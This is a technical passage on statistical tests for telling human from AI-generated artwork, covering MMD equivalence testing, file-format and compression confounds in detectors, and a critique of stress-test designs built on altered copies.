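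An equivalence test assumes that two distributions differ by at least a tolerance θ, rather than assuming they are the same. The examiner fixes θ in advance and declares the distributions equivalent only if the data provide enough evidence that the difference is smaller. This controls the risk of wrongly declaring two things equivalent, which is the error that matters when someone claims a test is robust. Equivalence tests were first used to check whether new, cheaper drugs work about as well as existing ones.

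Liu and Gandy propose an equivalence test based on MMD. It uses bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the data to estimate sampling error:

1. Measure the MMD between the two sets, without squaring it.
2. Draw works at random from the first set, allowing repeats, until there is a new set of the same size. Measure its MMD from the first set.
3. Do the same for the second set, and add the two distances.
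4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and find the value that 95% of the sums stay below. This is the allowance for sampling error.
5. Add the allowance to the MMD from step 1. If the total is below θ, declare the distributions equivalent.

The true distance between the sources can't exceed the measured distance plus each sample's distance from its own source. The allowance is an estimate of how large those last two distances might be.

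A simpler version assumes the estimate follows a bell curve. Liu and Gandy show that this assumption fails when the tolerance is small, because estimates near zero are distributed differently. When they compared handwritten 1s with a mixture of 1s and 3s, the simpler version declared equivalence too often when the true difference was at or beyond the tolerance. The bootstrapped version kept these errors under control, but it is more conservative, so it also misses more cases of real equivalence.

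### Using the distance between art movements as a tolerance

Mukherjee and Chang measured MMD² between human art movements to give their distances a scale. It was 0.027 between Impressionism and Realism, 0.744 between Baroque and Surrealism, and 0.859 between Art Nouveau and ukiyo-e. They treat 0.027 as a noise floor.

An examiner could use that floor as the tolerance and treat a perturbation as harmless only if the upper confidence bound on its MMD² is below 0.027. The invented results below show how this differs from checking for a significant difference.

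| Estimated MMD² | Confidence bounds | Ordinary test | Tolerance of 0.027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | below 0 to 0.015 | No difference found | Harmless |
| 0.010 | below 0 to 0.040 | No difference found | Undecided |
| 0.018 | 0.012 to 0.024 | Difference found | Harmless |
| 0.060 | 0.045 to 0.075 | Difference found | Too large |

With an estimate of 0.010, the examiner could report a pass under the ordinary test, even though the data are also compatible with an effect larger than the distance between Impressionism and Realism. With an estimate of 0.018, the ordinary test detects a real change, but one that is within the tolerance.

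Meeting this standard takes many more images than finding a difference. Liu and Gandy's tolerance applies to the unsquared MMD, so 0.027 becomes √0.027, or 0.164. When σ is the median distance, a typical pair of works has a similarity of about 0.61. A rough calculation from that figure suggests that even two sets from the same source would need about 170 images each to pass the bootstrapped test for equivalence. With 30 per set, the smallest tolerance the judge could plausibly meet is an MMD² of about 0.15.

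That calculation applies to two independent sets, which Liu and Gandy's test assumes. A stress test compares paintings with altered copies of the same paintings, so the sets are not independent, but the examiner can use the bound 2(1 − s) instead. Suppose the examiner compresses 30 documented paintings, and the similarity between each painting and its copy averages 0.992, with a standard deviation of 0.006. If the paintings are independent of one another, the lower 95% confidence bound on the average is about 0.990. The upper bound on MMD² is then about 0.020, which is within the tolerance even with only 30 works.

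The choice of 0.027 is still arbitrary. AI-ArtBench has ten styles, which make 45 possible pairs, and nothing makes Impressionism and Realism the right pair for measuring harmless damage. Art historians consider the two different enough to name separately. A tolerance that large might be adequate for telling human art from Stable Diffusion's, but it could be far too loose for telling a painter from a careful imitator.

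The value is also specific to one procedure. Mukherjee and Chang reset the bandwidth for every comparison, and UMAP probably altered the distances in that analysis. An examiner who skips UMAP or uses a different embedding would have to measure the distance between the movements again.

Even a perturbation within the tolerance can matter if it moves human works towards generated ones. The triangle inequality limits the size of this effect, but the calculation has to use MMD because the inequality doesn't hold for MMD². Suppose the MMD² between human and Stable Diffusion works is 0.235, so that their MMD is 0.485. A perturbation with an MMD² of 0.027 has an MMD of 0.164, so in the worst case it could reduce the MMD between human and generated works to 0.321. This gives an MMD² of 0.103, less than half the original value. Most perturbations probably wouldn't push so directly towards the generator's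 output, but the examiner can check by measuring the distance to generated works before and after the perturbation.

Liu and Gandy suggest instead using the smallest tolerance that the test would have a chosen probability, such as 80%, of confirming if the two sources were identical. This avoids relying on art movements. However, the tolerance then grows as the number of images shrinks, so an examiner with less evidence would accept more damage. A better reference point for the judge might be the distance between two museums' photographs of the same painter's work, since everyone would agree to ignore that difference.

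### Tests that ignore noise or a few bad files

Another approach is to build the tolerance into the test. Law and colleagues designed two tests that allow each dataset to contain a different amount of random noise. They assume that the noise adds to the underlying values, is independent of them and is symmetric around zero. The noise must also meet a technical condition that Gaussian noise satisfies but uniform noise doesn't.

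One of their tests pairs each item x in one set with an item y in the other. If the two sources differ only in noise, any value of x − y is as likely as its negative. The test computes x − y for half the pairs and y − x for the other half, then checks whether the two groups of differences have the same distribution. Splitting the pairs halves the sample size, which makes real differences harder to detect.

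Their other test uses the Fourier transform of each distribution, which has an amplitude and a phase at every frequency. The kind of noise they assume changes only the amplitudes, so the test compares only the phases.

On simulated data, an ordinary test reported a difference even when the sets differed only slightly in noise. The subtraction test kept false alarms near the intended 5% despite large differences in noise. The phase test was better at finding real differences but gave too many false alarms when the noise was heavy. Law and colleagues also compared particle collisions that produced Higgs bosons with collisions that did not, using four basic measurements. The ordinary test clearly distinguished them, but the subtraction test reported a difference only about 5% of the time at every sample size, which matches its intended false alarm rate. Symmetric noise could therefore account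 for the difference the ordinary test found.

These guarantees are hard to extend to artwork. Gaussian noise is symmetric in the pixels, but a neural network transforms the pixels in complicated ways, so the resulting shift in the embedding may be asymmetric or depend on the picture. JPEG errors depend on the image even before the network processes it, and a white logo only brightens the pixels beneath it.

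The tests may also discard evidence. A generator might differ from a human painter mainly in producing less varied pictures. If the painter's works were distributed like the generator's plus some symmetric variation, both tests would treat the difference as noise. Law and colleagues recommend running one of their tests alongside an ordinary one, which would at least show the examiner that the two disagree.

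Schrab and Kim (2024), in *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, deal with a different problem, in which a few items may be completely wrong. The user chooses a number r, and the test keeps its false positive rate under control even if someone has replaced up to r items with anything at all. It does this by raising the threshold for rejection. With a Gaussian kernel and n works in the smaller set, the unsquared MMD has to exceed the usual permutation threshold by an extra

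2r√2 / n

In one experiment with 2,000 items per set, the ordinary MMD test always rejected once some items had been corrupted. The robust version, set to tolerate up to 800 corrupted items, kept false alarms below 5% within that limit and could still detect a difference when corruption went far enough beyond it.

A test that tolerates any r bad files would suit a reference set that may contain a few misattributed paintings or ruined scans. For 30 works and r = 3, the extra amount added to the rejection threshold is 0.28, which is large but well below the MMD of 0.485 between human and Stable Diffusion works. The test can't help when a messaging app has compressed every file, because once r reaches half of n, the extra amount equals the largest possible MMD, √2, and the test can never reject. Even a small r is a drawback for the judge, because a test that tolerates any three bad files also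 tolerates three generated pictures among 27 real paintings.

### Image-quality metrics are meant to flag distortion

Developers of image generators also compare sets of images through a neural network, but they want damage to count. The most common metric is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It uses Inception, an image classifier, to turn each image into 2,048 numbers. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the formula:

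FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^(1/2))

Here μᵣ and μ₉ are the average features of the real and generated images, Σᵣ and Σ₉ describe how the features vary together, and tr sums the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower score usually means more realistic images.

A quality metric should respond to blur and bad colour because they make a picture worse. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) assesses a new metric partly by shifting the colours of generated images and cropping them to the centre. The semantic test, however, should ignore mild colour shifts and crops. FID also responds to changes unrelated to the generator. According to *TRIG* (2026), Parmar, Zhang and Zhu showed that resizing and compression alter the Inception features and therefore the score.

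CMMD, a newer metric, is much closer to Mukherjee and Chang's test because it also computes MMD from CLIP embeddings with a Gaussian kernel. *M3-Score* (2026) reports that CMMD's developers found FID could improve when they distorted images, whereas CMMD behaved consistently. That is a strength in a quality metric, but it also means that combining CLIP with MMD doesn't by itself make a test robust to damage. The result also depends on the type of damage, the number of images, the kernel's bandwidth and any reduction in the embeddings' dimensions.

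*Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) describes CMMD as using a fixed bandwidth of 10, so every comparison uses the same scale. An examiner could also fix the bandwidth, but 10 would be a poor choice here. If each embedding has length 1, as Mukherjee and Chang's CLIP embeddings do before UMAP, no two are more than 2 apart. A bandwidth of 10 then gives every pair a similarity of at least 0.98, and MMD² can't exceed 0.04, so a tolerance of 0.027 would allow almost any change. The examiner could instead set the bandwidth once, from a reference collection, and use it both to measure the distance between movements and to run the stress test.

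## Matching file formats and processing before comparing

A tolerance limits how much an image may differ from its own altered copy, but it doesn't help when the two sets being compared have different file histories from the start. If a gallery stores its documented paintings as JPEGs and an entrant supplies PNGs, which lose nothing when saved, a program that reads only the file type can sort the two sets perfectly without any information about who made them. Removing the file type doesn't solve the problem, because JPEG compression also changes the pixels. A difference like this, which coincides with the one the examiner cares about, is called a confound.

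Differences in file history do the most harm when they line up with the groups being compared. Ramos and colleagues tested embedding networks that identified the subject of a photograph by finding the most similar images in a labelled collection. Accuracy changed considerably, most of all for CLIP-type networks, when the images that shared the photograph's JPEG setting were exactly those with the same subject or exactly those with a different subject. When the settings were random, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal. Here, file history does line up with the groups, because all 30 entries went through a messaging app and none of the reference works did. If both sets had the same mix of file histories, the judge would probably have little trouble.

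### JPEG and size bias in a standard benchmark

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) documented the confound in GenImage, a widely used benchmark for detecting generated images. GenImage's real photographs are JPEGs, mostly saved at quality 96, while its generated images are PNGs. The other five datasets the paper surveyed had much the same split.

A separate ResNet50, a common convolutional network, was trained on each generator's images and tested on images from all eight generators. When the test images were compressed at quality 95, a change viewers would hardly notice, average accuracy was 53.9%, barely better than guessing. Nearly all the errors were generated images that the detectors labelled real.

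Compression might have destroyed the traces of generation, so another test used uncompressed photographs of faces, which had no such traces. A detector trained on Midjourney images classified 80.5% of these photographs as real. The share rose to 94.8% after compression at quality 95 and to 100% at quality 60. The detector had learned to use compression as a sign that an image was real.

Image size had a similar effect. The ResNet50 resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves traces that depend on the image's original size. A detector trained on 128 by 128 images from the generator BigGAN recognised most real photographs but did badly on those with a side of about 100 to 150 pixels. The Midjourney detector, trained on 1,024 by 1,024 images, did worse on large photographs.

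Grommelt and colleagues then matched the files by keeping only photographs saved at quality 96 and compressing the generated images once at the same setting. Detectors trained on these files averaged 67.2% on test images at quality 95, up from 53.9%. Matching did little for heavily compressed images, raising the average at quality 60 from 50.6% to only 55.1%.

They also matched size, using photographs with sides of 450 to 550 pixels and generators that produce 512 by 512 images. Average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, even though the training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. This step also balanced the subjects and changed the cropping, so size may not explain the whole gain. However, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 percentage points on Wukong, which generates images of the same size. This suggests that the shared size had inflated the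 earlier score.

The semantic distribution test isn't trained on labelled examples, so it can't learn this shortcut. But it responds to any difference between the sets that the embeddings record, so differences in file format or processing can still affect its result if the embeddings pick them up.

### Zhou and Wang's audit of training-free detectors

Some single-image detectors work without training on labelled examples. Zhou and Wang (2026) tested two of them in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, using 1,500 images from GenImage: 800 photographs and 100 images from each of seven generators. They compressed every image at JPEG quality 70 and again at quality 50.

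The first detector passes an image through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses it into a small grid of numbers and then rebuilds it. Generated images tend to change less than real ones. A second network measures the change, and Zhou and Wang tried both AlexNet and VGG-16 for this step. They prepared the images by either resizing the shorter side to 512 pixels before cropping or cropping at native size.

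| Version | AUROC before added compression | Quality 70 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, resized | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.762 |
| AlexNet, native size | 0.735 | 0.708 | 0.693 |
| VGG-16, resized | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.776 |
| VGG-16, native size | 0.785 | 0.725 | 0.694 |
| AlexNet, resized, all files first re-encoded at quality 95 | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.760 |
| VGG-16, resized, all files first re-encoded at quality 95 | 0.835 | 0.790 | 0.775 |

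In the first row, compression appears to help. Zhou and Wang attribute this to the file formats, because the photographs were already JPEGs and further compression initially degraded them less than it did the generated PNGs. Re-encoding every file at quality 95 before the test halved the rise in AUROC, from 0.022 to 0.011. They traced almost all of the remaining rise to BigGAN, for which AUROC went from 0.879 to 0.979.

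The figures for each generator suggest that BigGAN also caused most of the part of the rise that disappeared. Each generator supplied 100 images, so the overall AUROC is the average of the seven generators' AUROCs. Re-encoding at quality 95 raised BigGAN's AUROC from 0.812 to 0.879, which adds about 0.010 to the average. No other generator's AUROC changed by more than 0.012. The starting value in the table rose by 0.009, while the value at quality 50 hardly changed. The rise therefore shrank mainly because the first, light compression had already produced some of BigGAN's improvement. A general mismatch between JPEG and PNG should have affected the other generators too.

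Resizing the images mattered far more than this. With VGG-16, AUROC for BigGAN fell from 0.911 on resized images to 0.528 at native size, while AUROC for Midjourney rose from 0.834 to 0.989. Resizing enlarges BigGAN's 128-pixel images to four times their width and height, and the smooth result may be easy for the autoencoder to rebuild. If so, the detector was partly responding to enlargement, which a small scan of human-made art would also undergo.

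The second detector adds Gaussian noise to an image and measures how far its embedding moves. This noise is part of the test and separate from any noise the file picked up earlier. The method relies on the assumption that embeddings of real images move less than those of generated ones. Zhou and Wang varied the noise's standard deviation, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Noise | AUROC, all generators | BigGAN | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
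|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.793 | 0.967 | 0.534 |
| 0.05 | 0.691 | 0.933 | 0.405 |
| 0.10 | 0.614 | 0.851 | 0.336 |
| 0.30 | 0.361 | 0.446 | 0.149 |

For Stable Diffusion, the score reverses direction between the first two rows. At noise levels of 0.05 and above, its images withstand noise better than real photographs do. At 0.30, the average similarity between the embeddings of an image and its noisy copy was 0.650 for Stable Diffusion and 0.389 for photographs. Two independent runs gave closely matching scores, so the reversal is unlikely to come from the particular noise sampled. Zhou and Wang suggest that Stable Diffusion's images are smoother at small scales, but they haven't tested this.

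An AUROC of 0.149 is still informative, since reversing the score would give 0.851. But an examiner would have to know which generator to suspect before deciding whether to reverse it. Averaging this score with the autoencoder score didn't help. The best pair reached 0.829 on the files re-encoded at quality 95, just below the 0.835 of VGG-16 alone.

The audit used fairly old generators, and 100 images per generator are too few to draw firm conclusions from small differences. Because it used photographs, it doesn't show how large these effects would be on paintings. Its results still show that an examiner should fix the resizing method and noise level in advance, and check them on images of known origin from each suspected generator.

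### JPEG AI can make genuine images look synthetic

Ordinary JPEG compression made GenImage-trained detectors more likely to call a generated image real. JPEG AI, a compression standard published in February 2025, can make detectors call a real image generated. It uses one neural network to turn an image into a grid of numbers, which it rounds and stores. A second network enlarges the grid to rebuild the image, much as an image generator does. Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) found in *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* that this enlargement leaves spikes in the Fourier spectrum like those of generated images, but weaker.

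The table gives the share of genuine images that nine detectors flagged as synthetic before and after JPEG AI compression. The medians were calculated from these results. An uncompressed colour image normally uses 24 bits per pixel, so fewer bits mean heavier compression.

| Bits per pixel | Lowest of nine detectors | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 0% | 4% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 8% | 97% |
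| 0.5 | 2% | 38% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 65% | 99% |
| 0.12 | 16% | 72% | 99% |

At 0.5 bits per pixel, the compressed images scored 0.99 out of 1 on a standard measure of visual similarity to the originals, so several detectors could flag a human painting as AI-generated even though it looks undamaged. The detectors also differed widely. At 1.0 bit per pixel, five of the nine flagged 8% or fewer of the images, while one flagged almost all of them.

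These results concern single-image detectors and mostly photographic collections. An embedding trained to capture subject and style might be less affected, but this would need testing. Cannas and colleagues report preliminary evidence that adding JPEG AI images to a detector's training data reduces the errors. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) proposes ways to detect whether an image has been compressed with JPEG AI, and whether this happened more than once. It also uses the rounding of the stored numbers to tell a compressed genuine image from a generated one.

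Neural compression can also alter what a picture shows. *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* (2024) compares how readily several neural methods change an image's meaning when reconstructing it. A semantic test should flag such a change, but the change would not be evidence of who made the original.

### Image sizes and formats in AI-ArtBench

Mukherjee and Chang's main results on art depend on AI-ArtBench, so its files need the same check. Rammuni Silva and colleagues give the sizes of all three parts and the format of the generated images. *The ArtBench Dataset* describes how the human images were prepared.

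| Part | Size in pixels | Format | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 256 × 256 | Needs checking in the files | Downloaded from art websites, cropped to a central square, shrunk |
| Latent Diffusion | 256 × 256 | JPEG | Generated at this size |
| Stable Diffusion | 768 × 768 | JPEG | Generated at this size |

*The ArtBench Dataset* describes the human images as a set of folders, which doesn't establish their file format. Even if they are also JPEGs, their histories differ from those of the generated images. Somebody photographed or scanned each work by unknown methods, a website stored the result, and the dataset's makers then cropped and shrank it.

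The cropping also changes content. The dataset accepts pictures up to twice as long as they are wide, so cropping to a central square can remove up to half of a picture. The generators produced square images, so a test could partly be separating cropped compositions from complete ones.

Mukherjee and Chang describe passing the sampled images straight to CLIP, with no separate step to match their sizes or compression. The version of CLIP they used takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. Resizing to fit therefore shrinks the human and Latent Diffusion images only slightly, but reduces the Stable Diffusion images to less than a third of their width. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels and weakens compression traces, so the Stable Diffusion images probably reach the network with weaker traces than the human ones.

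Size can't explain the whole separation, because the human and Latent Diffusion images are the same size and the test told them apart in all ten styles. It could explain part of the greater distance to Stable Diffusion. In the April 2025 version of the study, Mukherjee and Chang found the two generators further from each other than either was from human art. Size alone wouldn't produce that pattern, because the human and Latent Diffusion images differ in size from Stable Diffusion's by the same amount.

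All three embeddings were computed from the same files, so their agreement doesn't rule out an effect of image size. One of them, Stable Diffusion's compressed representation, was a 64 by 64 grid, which corresponds to an image of 512 by 512 pixels. Software would have had to enlarge the human and Latent Diffusion images and shrink the Stable Diffusion ones to reach that size. Image size may also contribute to the finding that images from newer generators lie further from human art, since newer models generally produce larger images.

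File differences most likely enlarge some of the reported distances but don't create the separation. To check, someone could shrink the Stable Diffusion images to 256 by 256, save all three parts with the same JPEG settings and repeat the test, though the cropping would still be a problem.

### A procedure for matching files

The contest judge can apply the same reasoning to the 30 entries and 30 reference works:

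1. Keep an untouched copy of every file. Record its format, dimensions and JPEG quality, along with what is known about how it was photographed, edited and sent. Ask the entrant and the gallery for the earliest versions they have.
2. Choose a size and quality that every file can reach by losing detail. Enlarging a small image or saving a JPEG as a PNG doesn't restore anything.
3. Process both sets with the same software in the same order: crop, shrink, then compress once with ordinary JPEG.
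4. Run the test on the original files and on the matched files, keeping the embedding, bandwidth and number of works the same.
5. Compare two sets from the same source that have different file histories, to see how large a difference the files can produce by themselves.

If the test separates the entries from the reference works both before and after matching, the file differences that the judge removed can't fully explain the result. If it separates them only before matching, the difference may have come from the files, or matching may have destroyed evidence about the works. To check whether matching destroyed evidence, the judge can process a set of known human works and a set of known generated works in the same way. If the test still separates those sets with 30 works in each, lost evidence is a less likely explanation, though the entries may differ from the reference works more subtly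 than the known sets differ from each other.

For step 5, the gallery could send a second group of documented paintings by the same artist through the messaging app. The judge would compare them with the 30 reference works, which never went through it. Suppose the MMD² is 0.02 for this control (an MMD of 0.141) and 0.20 between the entries and the reference works (an MMD of 0.447). With a fixed bandwidth and ignoring sampling error, the triangle inequality implies that the MMD between the entries and the documented paintings sent through the app is at least 0.306. That is an MMD² of at least 0.094, so the app can't account for the whole difference. If the control MMD² were 0.20 instead, this lower bound would be zero, and the judge couldn't rule out that the app caused the whole difference.

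Different photographs of the same paintings would make an even better control, because the works would be identical. ArtBench removed many near-duplicates from the images it collected, including single works digitised in different places, which reduced the collection from 338,000 images to 270,000. Some of the discarded images would suit this purpose well.

Researchers who can choose their files have simpler options. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses a test collection in which all images, real and generated, are uncompressed. It also uses 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images from GenImage, with the generated ones compressed at a quality close to that of the real ones. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports separate results for compressed and uncompressed real images, so readers can see whether a detector's success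 depends on the format.

### What re-encoding cannot undo

Saving every file at the same quality doesn't give them the same compression history. Grommelt and colleagues point out that a second JPEG compression changes an image further, so images compressed twice still differ from those compressed once. Zhou and Wang's correction has this limitation because the photographs were already JPEGs before re-encoding and the generated images were not.

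Two JPEG files with the same final setting can still differ if one was saved earlier at another setting, because each save rounds the image data. Suppose an image contains 13 units of some fine pattern. Saving it once in steps of 4 stores the nearest multiple, 12. Saving it first in steps of 5 turns the 13 into 15, and saving it again in steps of 4 turns the 15 into 16. If the final save used steps of 20, both files would store 20. Heavier compression therefore hides more of the earlier history, but it also removes more of the picture.

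Re-encoding also doesn't remove differences in how images were photographed. Ramos and colleagues took 730 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same scene through a smartphone and an older digital camera. They tested whether embedding networks could match a query photograph to its pair among other photographs. Some networks were almost perfect when the wrong answers came from a different type of camera than the query, but found fewer than 85% of the matches when the wrong answers came from the same type. In a single trial, Rammuni Silva and colleagues used a phone to photograph van Gogh's *Starry Night* on a laptop screen, and their detector's classification flipped. Saving both versions at the same JPEG quality wouldn't undo the changes made by photographing the screen.

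Grommelt and colleagues cite research showing that diffusion models trained on JPEGs produce images with JPEG-like artifacts. A generated PNG may therefore contain these artifacts even if it has never been saved as a JPEG, and matching its file history to that of a painting would not remove them.

For physical paintings, the judge could avoid many of these problems by having one photographer take new pictures of both sets with the same camera and lighting. Work made on a computer has no physical original, so the earliest saved file is the best substitute.

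## Running the stress test with noise, watermarks and compression

Matching files removes the processing differences the examiner knows about, but some damage always remains. A stress test checks whether that damage can change the verdict. Mukherjee and Chang ran such tests on paintings and handwritten digits, using Gaussian noise and a grid watermark, and concluded that minor damage doesn't cause false positives. But their design pushes p-values towards 1 when the damage is mild, so the results support a weaker conclusion than the p-values suggest.

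### Results on paintings and digits

Mukherjee and Chang compared 200 human works in each of three styles with altered copies of the same 200 works. They picked the styles by distance from AI art. Realism is relatively close, Renaissance is in the middle and Post-Impressionism is far away. Strength is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) or signal-to-watermark ratio (SWR). At a ratio of 25, the standard deviation of the picture's pixels is 25 times that of the noise or watermark, and at 1 the two are equal. The table gives the p-value at each strength, and the test flags any p-value below 0.01.

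| SNR or SWR | Realism, noise | Renaissance, noise | Post-Impressionism, noise | Realism, grid | Renaissance, grid | Post-Impressionism, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
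| 3 | 0.07 | <0.01 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 1 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The test flags noisy Renaissance paintings at SNR 3 and below, and the other two styles at SNR 2 and below. It never flags the grid, where the lowest p-value is 0.31, for Realism at SWR 1.

The digit experiment used the same design, with 200 images each of the digits 1, 3 and 8.

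| Digit | Alteration | MMD² across all strengths | p at 25 to 3 | p at 2 | p at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noise | −0.005 to −0.004 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 3 | Noise | −0.004 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | Noise | −0.004 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Grid | −0.005 to −0.003 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Grid | −0.004 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | Grid | −0.004 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These results look even stronger, but they have little bearing on paintings. Mukherjee and Chang trained the digit network themselves, on images with added Gaussian noise. Its standard deviation was random, up to 1.0, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Pixels on that scale can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so even at SNR 1 the noise is within the range the network had learned to ignore. For the paintings, they used CLIP without further training.

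The digit table also contains no rejections. The same network easily separates different digits on clean images, but the stress test does not show that comparing originals with copies could have produced a rejection.

Neither experiment includes compression. Mukherjee and Chang list it with noise and watermarks as something that happens to real files, and after the digit experiment they write that minor compression artifacts don't compromise the verdict. But they report no results for JPEGs at any quality setting, so their study isn't evidence that the test still works after JPEG compression.

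### Why altered copies push the p-value towards 1

If an alteration has no effect and the test is valid, about one p-value in ten should be 0.9 or higher, but 31 of the 48 p-values in the table for paintings are that high.

This happens because each painting appears twice, once in each set. A permutation test relies on exchangeability. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that reordering the pooled items must leave their joint distribution unchanged if the two sources are the same. Copies violate this condition because a painting resembles its own copy far more than any other work, and the real division always puts the two in opposite sets, while a shuffle often puts them together.

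Suppose there are only two paintings, A and B, with a similarity of 0.6, and the copies are perfect. The average similarity within each set is 0.6. Between the sets there are four pairs, with similarities of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.6, which average 0.8. MMD² is therefore 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.8, or −0.4. Of the six ways to divide the four images into two labelled pairs, four put one version of each painting in each set and give −0.4. The other two put both versions of A in one set and both versions of B in the other, which gives 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6, or 0.8. Every shuffle therefore gives a value at least as high as the real result, so the p-value is 1.

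The same happens with n paintings. Let a be the average similarity between two different paintings. With perfect copies, the average within each set is a. Of the n² pairs between the sets, n match a painting with its own copy and score 1, and the other n(n − 1) average a. So

MMD² = 2a − (2 / n²)(n + n(n − 1)a) = −(2 / n)(1 − a)

With the median bandwidth, a is usually near 0.6, so for n = 200 the formula gives −0.004.

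That is the value in most of the digit table, so the formula explains both the sign and the size of the negative values. Mukherjee and Chang attribute them to the variance of the unbiased estimate, but variance would scatter the values on both sides of zero, and all 48 lie between −0.005 and −0.003.

To see that no relabelling can give a lower value, let V be the squared distance between the averages of the two sets in the space where the kernel measures distance. V can't be negative. A shuffle moves similarity scores between the "within" and "between" groups but leaves their total unchanged. For equal sets, a little algebra then gives

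MMD² = V × (2n − 1) / (2n − 2) − C

where C is the same for every relabelling. The real division of originals and perfect copies has V = 0, the lowest possible value. All R shuffles therefore give at least the real MMD², and p = (R + 1) / (R + 1) = 1. This holds for any kernel that gives identical images a score of 1, any embedding and any collection of works, so a p-value of 1.00 for a very mild alteration is built into the design.

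Stronger alterations have to overcome this offset before they can lower the p-value much. Let s be the average similarity between a painting and its own altered copy, and c the average similarity between a painting and the copy of a different painting. Then

MMD² = D − (2 / n)(s − c)

where D is the average similarity within the originals, plus the average within the copies, minus 2c. D measures the shift that the alteration causes in the set as a whole. The second term is the offset, which is largest when the alteration is mild and shrinks as copies lose their resemblance to their originals.

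The shuffled values average exactly zero, so the value for a mild alteration starts about 0.004 below them. In the April 2025 controls, chance alone produced values up to 0.0005 with 400 images per set, which suggests about 0.001 with 200. On those figures, a valid comparison would detect a shift of a little over 0.001, but this one needs a shift of about 0.005. Adding images doesn't fix the problem, because the offset and the chance variation shrink at the same rate. For a contest judge with 30 documented paintings, the offset would be (2/30) × 0.4, or about 0.027, which equals the distance Mukherjee and Chang measured between Impressionism and Realism.

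UMAP may also hide some of the damage. The researchers fitted it to the originals and copies together, and a painting's nearest neighbour is often its own copy. Since UMAP draws neighbours together, it may have pulled the copies back towards the originals. Repeating the experiment on the raw CLIP embeddings would show how much of the robustness comes from CLIP.

The p-values still give a rough estimate of the size of the shifts. The distribution of shuffled values has a longer tail above zero than below, so a p-value above 0.5 generally means that MMD² was negative and D was smaller than the offset. Noise at SNR 10 therefore shifted all three styles by less than about 0.004, well within a tolerance of 0.027. The same is true of the grid at every strength except SWR 1 on Realism. These shifts were small, at least after UMAP, though the p-values don't show that they were absent.

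### Designs that give valid p-values

The simplest repair is to shuffle the labels within each pair instead of across all 400 images. For each painting, the examiner tosses a coin and swaps the labels "original" and "copy" if it lands heads, which gives 2ⁿ equally likely relabellings for n pairs. Zhang, Chen and Zhou (2020), in *A new non-parametric test for multivariate paired data*, explain that shuffling the whole pool fails for paired data because it assumes that the two samples are independent. In their application to Alzheimer's research, they report that methods which ignored the pairing could find men and women well matched on background characteristics when paired t-tests did not. Ignoring the pairs in the artwork experiment also hides a difference.

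The calculation needs one number for each pair of paintings i and j. With x for originals and y for copies,

hᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ)

The average of these numbers over all pairs of different paintings is D. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014) uses the same expression for MMD with matched samples. No painting is compared with its own copy, so the offset disappears. Swapping the labels of painting i reverses the sign of hᵢⱼ for every j, so the examiner can compute the numbers once and multiply them by random signs. *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models* (2025) proves that this shortcut is equivalent to random swapping for a related test. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) proves that, for another test of this type, the method controls false positives exactly at any sample size if the p-value formula includes the +1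 terms.

Swapping all the labels at once leaves D unchanged, so the smallest exact p-value with n paintings is 2/2ⁿ. A verdict at the 0.01 level therefore needs at least eight paintings, and ten would leave a comfortable margin.

The swap test is very sensitive because each painting is its own control. With 200 pairs, it will probably detect compression that no viewer would notice, so the examiner would still have to compare D with the tolerance.

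It also tests a stricter hypothesis than that the two sets have the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a treatment that helps some patients and harms others but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Compression could move smooth paintings one way and heavily textured ones the other, so a rejection doesn't by itself prove that the set as a whole has moved.

The examiner can instead avoid pairs by splitting the 200 works at random, keeping related works together, then altering one half and comparing it with the untouched half. No painting appears twice, so the ordinary permutation test is valid as long as the works are independent. This is also closer to the judge's problem, since the entries and the reference works are different pictures. However, the test is less sensitive because each set has only 100 works and the variation between paintings no longer cancels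 out.

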